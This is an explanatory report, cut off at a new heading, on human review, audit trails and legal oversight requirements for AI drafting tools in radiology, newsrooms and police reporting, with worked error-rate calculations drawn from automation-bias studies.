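# Human review and audit trails for multimodal AI in healthcare, journalism and law

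## What the AI produces and who checks it

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. Hospitals, newsrooms, police departments, law firms and courts use these models to draft documents that other people will act on. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a reviewer checks a particular output before anyone relies on it and has the power to accept, change or reject it.

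In late 2023, radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a group of twelve hospitals in Illinois, began working from X-ray reports drafted by a model. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) describe the routine in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*. A server receives each completed image with a few clinical details, and about three seconds later a draft is available in the radiologist's usual reporting software. The radiologist looks at the X-ray, corrects the draft and finalises the report, which other doctors rely on to treat the patient. Some hospitals add a second reviewer. In the workflow described in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a radiologist edits the draft, then a senior physician verifies the report and signs it electronically.

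Suppose a reporter records an interview with the head of a local hospital. A model transcribes the recording and condenses it into six paragraphs with quotations, which an editor trims and publishes. The hospital head said that the maternity ward would not close before spring, but the summary has it closing in spring. The sentence is clear and newsworthy, so the editor has no reason to question it.

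American police officers have a comparable tool, Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. Associated Press (2024) described an early user, an Oklahoma City sergeant, who had the software draft his report on a nearly hour-long search for a group of suspects. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing it. *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (ABC15, 2026) describes the steps in a later trial. After the officer's footage uploads, the software transcribes the audio and drafts a narrative, which the officer edits. The officer must then sign a statement that the account is accurate before the report can enter the department's records. In Phoenix, every draft also contains a deliberate error that the officer has to find before signing. This signature is a sign-off, the recorded act by which a reviewer takes responsibility for an output.

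### How a draft can be fluent and wrong

The Northwestern model's image encoder takes the new X-ray and an earlier one, placed side by side, and turns them into numbers that represent their visual features. A text decoder, which is a small language model, receives those numbers along with the reason for the examination and the name of the procedure. It then generates the report a fragment of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. In *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, Ferguson describes police software as applying a language model's predictive text to the transcript of body-camera audio. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Draft One does not process the video, so anything that happened silently is missing from the report until the officer types it in.

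Developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models learn the form of that writing most reliably. A decoder trained on radiology reports will produce a well-organised report whether or not it received information about the finding from the image. Good prose from a junior doctor is at least weak evidence that the doctor looked carefully, but it is hardly any evidence that a model did. The civil-liberties organisation ACLU (2024) made much the same complaint about language models, saying that they imitate human writing amazingly well and are prone to unpredictable errors, known as hallucinations.

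Huang and colleagues reviewed nine X-rays that their model had failed to flag. Each showed a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) that had led the radiologist to contact the treating team. Radiologists had described all but one as small, suspected or uncertain. The model had generated text stating that there was no significant pneumothorax. That statement is correct for most patients, and a reader can't tell from the wording when it is wrong.

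Some errors in AI-drafted police reports are harder for a reviewer to catch than others. Sims, in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*, describes a test in Heber City, Utah, in which a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The officer editing the draft caught the error. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, retell a case from Australia in which a draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life. In the footage, the woman had told police that there had been no threats. An officer caught this error while testing the tool on a past case. The frog is obviously a mistake, but the threat is plausible in a police report, so a reviewer would have to check the recording or remember the conversation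 well to know that it is false.

The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a comparison of chest X-ray reports that found clinically significant errors in both the clinicians' reports and the model's. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* says a radiologist still has to review fully automated reports before anyone uses them, because they contain occasional inaccuracies and omissions.

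### Where a person can step in

In all three opening cases, a person reviews every output before release. This arrangement is the most thorough and takes the most labor, since the reviewer has to repeat much of the work that the model was supposed to save. At Northwestern, radiologists needed an average of 160 seconds per report with a draft and 189 seconds without one. Checking uses up some of the time that the draft saves, so the obvious way to save more time is to check less.

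An organisation can instead send a person only the outputs that some rule or program has flagged. Reviewers then see only the errors that the flag picks up. Huang and colleagues tested such a program in shadow mode, running it on live cases without showing its alerts to clinicians. It screened 97,651 X-ray studies for urgent, unexpected pneumothorax and flagged 78. In a retrospective count, 33 studies met the researchers' criteria, and the program had flagged 24 of them. It missed the other nine, whose drafts contained reassuring text, because it relied on the wording of the model's own draft and could not detect what the draft left out. Radiologists still read every image, so the misses put no patient at risk, but a hospital that read only the flagged studies would have missed all nine cases.

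Reviewers can also check a sample of finished work. The Northwestern team randomly selected 800 finished reports, half of them from before the model was introduced, and had other radiologists grade them without knowing which half each report came from. This kind of review comes too late to help the patients in the sample, but it can show how well the whole process performs, which nobody can judge from a single report.

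The last resort is to stop the system. The head of a clinical service might suspend the tool for one kind of examination and notify the vendor. An editor might switch off automatic summaries after the second invented quotation. This is the right remedy for a recurring fault, because correcting it case by case works only if every reviewer notices it every time.

A human is "in the loop" when they take part in an individual decision, "on the loop" when they supervise the process and can intervene without handling each case, and "off the loop" when they do neither. A radiologist who corrects a draft is in the loop, and a senior colleague who watches the monthly figures is on it. The boundary between the two is not sharply defined. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines "in the loop" to include some people whom others would call "on the loop".

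A human in the loop need not be effective, since somebody who approves everything unread still counts. Axon offers police departments features that guard against careless approval by planting errors in drafts and requiring a minimum amount of editing. The public records behind Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) show that departments almost uniformly switched such features off, though their officers remained in the loop.

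### Human oversight and its layers

Human oversight comprises the people, tools and duties involved in monitoring an AI system and intervening in it, including the review of single outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity by people who aim at "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system does a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

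Because the definition requires oversight to be "deliberate", an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. A radiologist happening to notice odd drafts between other tasks does not count as oversight. "Sufficiently" is vaguer, because the definition leaves somebody to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Their worked medical example is a head CT scan, but the scheme carries over to the chest X-ray without much strain:

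- **Real-time oversight** deals with the single output before it does harm. The radiologist sees that the draft has missed a pneumothorax and rewrites the sentence.
- **Systemic oversight** looks across many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it. A senior radiologist might find that drafts keep missing small pneumothoraxes on images from one portable scanner, and the developers retrain the model.
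- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer at the hospital, or a regulator outside it, can order retraining or restrict the model's use.

One person may fill several of these roles. For example, the radiologist who corrects an AI draft may also be the only person in a position to report a recurring error to the people who can fix it. If she is busy and corrects the draft without reporting the error, her patient is safe, but the next radiologist will face the same problem.

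The framework also ranks what oversight can achieve in three levels, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, if no usable draft arrives, the radiologist dictates the report from scratch. In *error detection*, the radiologist has to recognise that a draft that reads well is wrong, and decide to override it. In *synergy*, the radiologist has to correct the bad drafts and leave the good ones alone, well enough that doctor and model together do better than either would separately.

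By this measure the Northwestern results are modest. The graders found no difference in clinical accuracy between reports that radiologists wrote with the model and those they wrote without it, so the gain was in time. The study did not test the model reporting alone, a comparison that is also needed to show synergy. It also leaves unclear how well the radiologists detected errors, because the graders saw only finished reports. Measuring that would require knowing how many drafts were wrong and what share of those the radiologists corrected (the catch rate). Equal accuracy in the finished reports could result from either a few bad drafts or many good corrections.

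### Checked, recorded, explained

Review is easily confused with two other safeguards, and the simplest way to keep them apart is by the question that each one answers.

In a human review, someone checks the AI's output. An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system produced and what people did with it. An explanation describes why the system produced a particular output. For the X-ray, it might be a coloured overlay marking the part of the lung that most influenced the result. The overlay can help a radiologist check the result, but it does not show that anyone checked it.

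A reviewer's sign-off can carry little weight when no record shows what the AI wrote, as happened after an arrest in Gilbert, Arizona. At the foot of the report, the officer acknowledged using Draft One and added, "I have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits". ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that the court commissioner rejected the felony allegation on other grounds and found probable cause for the misdemeanours. But he gave the evidence limited weight because he had so little information about how much of the narrative came from the AI. The officer may well have checked every line, but nobody else could tell. EFF maintains that there is no meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One. Northwestern's database, by contrast, keeps each draft next to the final report, so a later investigator can see what the radiologist changed.

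### What is at stake in each field

A missed word causes different harm in a hospital, a newspaper and a court file. *AI Safety* reports on a workshop that CASMI, a Northwestern University centre, held with practitioners from medicine, journalism and law. It argues for working out harms field by field, because abstractions such as fairness and transparency are nearly impossible to put into practice. The three opening cases compare roughly as follows.

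| | X-ray report | Published interview | Police report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | The patient | The person quoted, and readers | The suspect, sometimes the victim |
| How fast | Within minutes in an emergency; over months for a missed tumour | From the moment of publication | Often within days, at a first hearing |
| Can it be undone? | The report can; lost treatment time cannot | In part: a correction misses many who read the original | Charges can fall away; time in jail cannot be returned |
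| Who answers for it | The signing radiologist and the hospital | The editor and the publisher | The signing officer and the department |

Medicine has the shortest deadlines, but a case often gets a second look because someone orders another image if the patient gets worse. Radiologists can also attach a correction to a finished report. At Northwestern, they did so for 17 of 11,980 reports written with the model, compared with 16 of 11,980 before it was introduced. A person misquoted in a newspaper usually knows it and can complain.

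The police report is the hardest of the three to correct, because it may never be challenged. In a July 2024 email to Axon, obtained by Mother Jones, a police captain in Lafayette, Indiana, wrote that he knew of no Draft One report that had gone through a live court setting, but that he could "almost guarantee" such reports had been part of plea deals. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up the trial at which a lawyer could have played the recording and questioned the officer about any difference between it and the report.

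In all three fields, responsibility starts with the person who signed or published the work. Crootof and colleagues distinguish between keeping a human in the loop to correct errors and keeping one there to be accountable. A signature can make someone accountable without helping to correct errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that blame for a failure can shift in this way from the designers and the organisation to the individual overseer. That shift is hard to defend when the overseer had neither the time to compare the draft with its source nor the authority to stop using the tool.

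## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Whether a reviewer has enough time and authority is partly a legal question. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the design of certain AI systems and for the organisations that use them. Data protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, so regulators and courts sometimes have to decide whether the person who approved a decision played any real part in it. The United Kingdom recently rewrote its version of that test.

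### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The Act's detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems, whose faults could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. An X-ray reporting tool sold in the EU would usually qualify as high-risk through medical device law. Police and court tools qualify only for certain listed uses, and a newsroom's summariser is not listed.

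The duties fall on the provider, which places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, Article 14 gives providers duties of design and information and deployers operational ones. The provider must make effective oversight possible while the system is in use. It can build a measure into the product, such as a screen that blocks signing until the radiologist has opened the image. It can also specify one for the hospital to carry out, such as a rule that trainees never sign alone.

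Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, beginning with understanding its capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies. For example, a radiologist would need the provider to tell her that a model tends to miss small pneumothoraces.

The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking or to miss what the system did not flag. This requirement is unusual because awareness is a state of mind. A provider can easily prove that it displayed a warning, but it would need an experiment to prove that the warning changed anyone's behaviour.

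The next requirement is to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. A radiologist might take a confidence value of 0.8 in a draft report to mean that four out of five such findings are real, but that reading is justified only if the developer has checked the values against actual outcomes.

The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. For a drafting tool, the safe state might be the old dictation software without drafts.

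All five items apply only "as appropriate and proportionate" and describe what the system must make possible, so a provider could comply fully even if every overseer in a particular hospital approved drafts unread. A stricter rule applies only to software that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

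Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Neither article mentions working time or caseload, so a reviewer with too little time would have to rely on the word "support". Article 26 otherwise leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

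### What changed in 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a listed use, such as recruitment or certain police work. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products, including most medical AI. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

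The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly. The preamble extends the exemption to further units of the same type and model. A private clinic could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to properly staff human oversight of it. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

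To relieve smaller firms, legislators also used the amendment to soften the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 and covers far more than high-risk systems. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development" of it, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A newsroom has no Article 26 duty, so this is the only rule in the Act about what its reviewers should know, and a short optional course might satisfy it.

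A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission further reduce specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in regulated products. It can do so where product law already protects people equally well or better, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. These articles include Article 14 but not Article 26, so a manufacturer of X-ray software might be excused from part of its design duty while the hospital kept its staffing duty in full. The effect will depend largely on what the Commission accepts as equivalent protection. Medical device law, for instance, requires manufacturers to reduce use errors but does not mention automation bias.

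The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. Until it does, organisations have to work from national advice. The Spanish AI supervisory authority, AESIA (2025), has published a guideline on human oversight with practical recommendations to use until the European standards are available. AESIA plans to revise the guideline in light of the amendment.

### Decisions "based solely" on automation

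The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has included a test of human involvement since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Even then, people generally keep safeguards such as human intervention and the chance to contest the decision. A separate directive sets a comparable rule for police work.

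Europe's data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, which rules out paying somebody just to click "approve", even though a literal reading of "solely" might allow it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

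The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method only in outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, since the agency would have made no decision and the bank would have had no information about the score.

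The judgment matters for review because having a human at the end of the chain did not take the arrangement outside the rules on automated decisions. It is unclear how far the judgment extends, since the Court was dealing with credit scores and set no threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on one. A high rate of agreement can't prove strong reliance on its own, because a careful reviewer of an excellent system would also agree with it nearly every time. Better evidence would be what the reviewer looked at and whether she ever departed from the system's answer when she had reason to.

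In the UK, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases count as meaningful involvement. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR prohibits significant automated decisions, with exceptions, whereas the UK now generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. The UK keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, including health data.

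The ICO, the British data protection regulator, explains meaningful involvement in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which it put under review after the 2025 Act became law. Reviewers have to weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all available input data and take other relevant factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the system. These requirements are more concrete than anything in the AI Act. A police supervisor who reads only the AI's narrative, without watching the footage, has not considered the input data.

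### The draft European standard

Engineers need more detail to build "properly understand" into a product, and a standard is supposed to supply it. The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. Spanish and German guidance from last winter still refers to part 1 of the series, which then covered oversight together with logging and transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes the new part as not sector-specific and aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

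BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British edition of the draft, appeared on 30 July. DIN, Germany's national standards body, opened its edition to public comment in August, with a deadline of 7 October 2026. The draft is therefore at the enquiry stage, and its requirements can still change. DIN sells the full text but publishes the contents list for free. The list contains only clause titles, so it shows what the standard covers but not how demanding it is.

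The contents list of DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Checking a sample of finished reports would presumably be retrospective, and a program that sends only flagged X-rays to a radiologist would be alert-triggered. The most common arrangement, in which a person checks every draft before release, is harder to place. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect.

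Separate clauses cover awareness of automation bias and testing for it. If the final text requires providers to run such tests with realistic users, it will add a requirement that Article 14 lacks. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

The draft also separates four functions that Article 14 groups together. In the X-ray example, *disregarding* the tool's output might mean writing the report without it, and *overriding* it might mean replacing "no pneumothorax" with the correct finding. *Reversing* an output would mean undoing something that has already taken effect, such as a report that has reached the ward. A *safe state transition* would shut the tool down without losing half-finished reports. A product can easily offer some of these functions without the others, since overriding needs only an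 edit box, while reversing requires a record of where the report has gone.

In October 2025, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition. If they do this for part 3, the first published version would not reflect any objection a hospital group made this summer. The standard would gain its full legal weight only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it will then be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

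### The conditions these rules share

Together, these sources suggest five conditions for a meaningful review. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system and the subject, access to the source material, time, authority, and enough independence to reach her own view. No single text contains all five conditions, and finding some of them requires a generous reading.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy, law, psychology and computer science to reach a similar set of requirements. An overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, and epistemic access, meaning knowledge of what is relevant about the situation. The overseer also needs the self-control to decide on a course of action and carry it through, and intentions that fit the role.

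| Condition | AI Act | Data protection guidance | Headings in the draft standard | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understanding limits, interpreting output, training | Competence | Interpretation support, training material | Epistemic access |
| Source material | Implied by correct interpretation | All relevant data | None by name | Epistemic access |
| Time | At most implied by "support" | Not named | Reaction timeframe, overload | Partly self-control |
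| Authority | Power to override and stop | Power to change the decision | Disregard, override, reverse, safe state | Causal power |
| Independence | Separate checks, for biometric matches only | Actual influence on the result | Independence mechanisms, for biometric matches only | Partly fitting intentions |

The lists differ most on motive. A reviewer with perfect knowledge and full authority might still approve everything because her bonus depends on speed, and Sterz and colleagues would not call her oversight effective. The legal texts do not cover the reviewer's motives, and could reach the problem only indirectly, through the deployer that designed the bonus. But the legal lists make it easier to check whether an organisation has done its part. An inspector can find out whether a reviewer could open the original recording, but would struggle to establish her intentions.

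### Three hundred approvals a day

The number of AI outputs a reviewer approves in a shift can't show whether she checked them properly unless the length and difficulty of the sources are also known. A reviewer who approves 300 outputs in eight hours, without a break, has 96 seconds for each. If they are X-ray reports, she is either skipping part of the job or working much faster than the Northwestern radiologists, who averaged 160 seconds per report with a draft and would need more than thirteen hours for 300. If they are summaries of hour-long recordings, she can't be checking them against the source. But if they are one-line captions for photographs on her screen, 96 seconds is more than enough.

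The other conditions for meaningful review can fail even when the reviewer has enough time. She may see the summary but not the recording. Her employer may give her formal authority to reject outputs but require a written justification only for rejections, which makes rejecting more work than approving. Or her manager may rank reviewers by how many items they clear.

A reviewer's approval record can also help show whether she is catching errors. Suppose that 2% of outputs contain an error and that errors occur independently. The chance that a day's batch of 300 contains none is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. If she approves everything unchanged for one day, that could be luck, but a month of such days would be strong evidence that she is missing errors. This calculation requires knowing the error rate, so someone must independently check a sample.

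The legal consequences depend on which law applies. Under the AI Act, the provider may have done nothing wrong, since its product allowed the reviewer to override every output. The deployer could be in breach of Article 26 if it gave her too little support, though it could point out that the Act sets no maximum caseload. Under the GDPR, outputs that significantly affect people count as automated decisions if her approval is a token gesture, and the organisation then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. In the UK, it would need to provide the statutory safeguards. Neither the GDPR nor the UK rule would help the reader of a badly summarised interview, because a news article is not normally a decision about its reader.

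*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains why turning all this into a checklist for inspectors might not work. A list copied from Article 14 is too general, but a more detailed one could keep growing, down to specific skills or a maximum duration for oversight tasks. It is also unclear how often the assessment should be repeated. Testing empirically whether overseers are effective is more convincing but costs far more.

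### Do these rules protect the public or the system?

Some critics think that better conditions would not solve the problem. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm by legitimising flawed tools. An agency can add a human check to justify adopting an unreliable algorithm that it could not otherwise defend, which gives the public a false sense of security.

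The human who reviews an automated system's output can also be blamed when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if she had little control over what happened. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which public accounts concentrated on the operators' errors. A radiologist signing her 280th report of the day is in much the same position.

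Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a trap in which policymakers assume that a person and a machine will each contribute their strengths, when the combination can just as easily inherit the weaknesses of both. They count nine roles that a human in the loop might play, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and preserving the dignity of the people it affects. They recommend stating which role the human has and then designing the whole system around it. For example, someone whose role is to hear an applicant's side of the story needs time for conversation, and someone whose role is to catch errors needs the source material.

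Defenders of the AI Act can answer part of this criticism. Human oversight is only one of the requirements for a high-risk system, alongside risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the other requirements are applied. A provider can't lawfully sell an inaccurate system and rely on a radiologist to correct it. The duties also fall on organisations. The Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for providers and most deployers that neglect these obligations, but it doesn't make careless reviewing by an employee an offence. A documented lack of training or authority would then count against the hospital, whereas in a crumple zone the blame falls on the reviewer.

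That reply is stronger in theory than in a hospital. The radiologist still answers to her employer, her licensing body and perhaps a civil court, and Article 26 gives her no defence there. Green's proposal would place the burden much earlier, before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and the justification would then go to democratic review. The Act has no such public vote. Testing for automation bias could supply some of the evidence if the final standard makes it mandatory and the tests use people working at realistic speed.

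Abolishing the review requirement would not solve the problem either, because weak systems would remain in use and nobody would be entitled to overrule them. But the present rules are weakest on the point the objection raises. They specify what a reviewer should know and be able to do, but none of them sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers must catch. An organisation can therefore meet every condition on the list without finding out how many wrong outputs its reviewers missed.

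## How reviewers catch errors and how they miss them

The law doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so the only way to learn what they catch is to give them outputs with known errors and count how many they find. Researchers have done this mostly with doctors. Their results are easier to understand if we first look at what happens during a single review, which takes a minute or two.

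### Where errors enter a review

A radiologist reviewing an X-ray report sees a draft and may or may not form her own view of the image. She compares the draft with the image, then decides whether to accept, change or reject the draft.

Reading an AI's draft before forming a judgement can pull a reviewer towards the draft's conclusions. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to an early piece of information. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with a model's estimate on the screen. In a statistical analysis of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the model's figure 0.44. Poor estimates from the model also influenced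 the experts, though less than good ones did.

A radiologist who never forms her own view has nothing to compare with the AI's draft. She may then accept a finding that isn't there (an error of commission) or overlook one that the draft leaves out (an error of omission). Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the draft prompts her to look. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so the drop may not be as large in practice.

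Reviewers can also miss errors when they do check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that did not show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread that evidence when they had it. An editor who reads a summary for clarity and spelling is also running a generic check, which can't reveal that the summary misreports what the hospital head said.

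A reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that a check has worked. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a new display that stated a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

A radiologist who doubts an AI finding may not act on the doubt. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) report in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* that two radiologists would feel compelled to order follow-up for such a finding because ignoring it could have legal repercussions. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and change a correct draft, introducing an error that would not exist without the review. For example, a radiologist might add a doubtful pneumothorax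 to a correct report, and the patient would then have an unnecessary scan.

### The error rate after review

Let p be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly change. The error rate after review is then

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

where p(1 − c) covers the errors that slip through and (1 − p)f the errors that reviewers add.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 5% are wrong. Reviewers correct 65% of the wrong outputs but make 2% of the right ones wrong. On average, they correct 32.5 of the 50 wrong outputs, miss 17.5, and introduce errors into 19 of the 950 right ones. That leaves 36.5 wrong outputs, only 27% fewer than before review, and the reviewers introduced more than half of the remaining errors.

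Review stops helping when reviewers add as many errors as they remove. This happens at f = pc / (1 − p), where p is the model's error rate, c is the share of errors reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct outputs they spoil. In this example the threshold for f is about 3.4%. If the hospital switches to a better model that is wrong only 1% of the time and the catch rate stays the same, the threshold falls to about 0.66%. Reviewers who still spoil 2% of correct outputs would then increase the errors per 1,000 outputs from 10 to 23.3.

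The formula counts every error equally, which is a serious simplification. A hospital might accept ten needless follow-up scans to avoid one missed tumour. The formula also assumes that every error a reviewer catches gets fixed, although the reviewer may replace one wrong statement with another. Still, it shows why an organisation needs to know f as well as c. An investigation after a missed tumour may reveal a wrong draft that somebody approved, but few organisations look for correct drafts that a reviewer made worse.

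### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues recorded physicians' answers before showing them the AI's, so their data show both kinds of change. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up and cites medical texts. They rated whether each cited text supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or revise their own. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

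Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues use two measures to separate useful trust from harmful trust. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person who was first wrong adopts the AI's answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person who was first right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always obeyed the AI would score 100% on RAIR and zero on RSR. The physicians scored 64.3% on RAIR and 64.6% on RSR, so they used some judgement about when to follow CORA.

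The RSR of 64.6% leaves out every case in which the physician was wrong too, so it is not a catch rate. The published counts are detailed enough to work out all four combinations.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The RSR is 31 out of 48, meaning that the physicians kept their right answer in 31 of the 48 decisions in which they started out right and CORA was wrong. The catch rate is lower, at 34%, because it includes all 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, and the physicians never reached the right answer when they had also started out wrong.

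With the same counts, the formula gives an error rate of 17.4% after review, higher than CORA's own 12.5%. The catch rate was 34%, and physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, so f was about 10.4%. In most of those 67 cases, physicians kept their own wrong answer rather than changing a correct draft, so f could be lower where reviewers only edit. The questions also came from examinations and benchmarks, each with a single best answer, and physicians had no patient to question or examine.

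When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) where they judged that none of its citations supported its answer, but in 8 of 23 (34.8%) where they judged that at least one did. Physicians also adopted correct advice more often when they thought the citations supported it (76.9%) than when they did not (34.0%).

The physicians themselves judged which cases counted as supported, after seeing CORA's answer. The study did not randomly assign good and bad citations. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have been more willing to see support in the text, or harder questions may have led to both the misjudged citation and the change of mind. With only 23 cases, the confidence interval runs from about 17% to 53%. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show that the citations caused the difference.

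Trusting an answer with supporting citations was reasonable on average. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. A rule that works this well is hard for reviewers to give up, even though it fails on the few wrong answers with convincing citations.

### Different studies, different denominators

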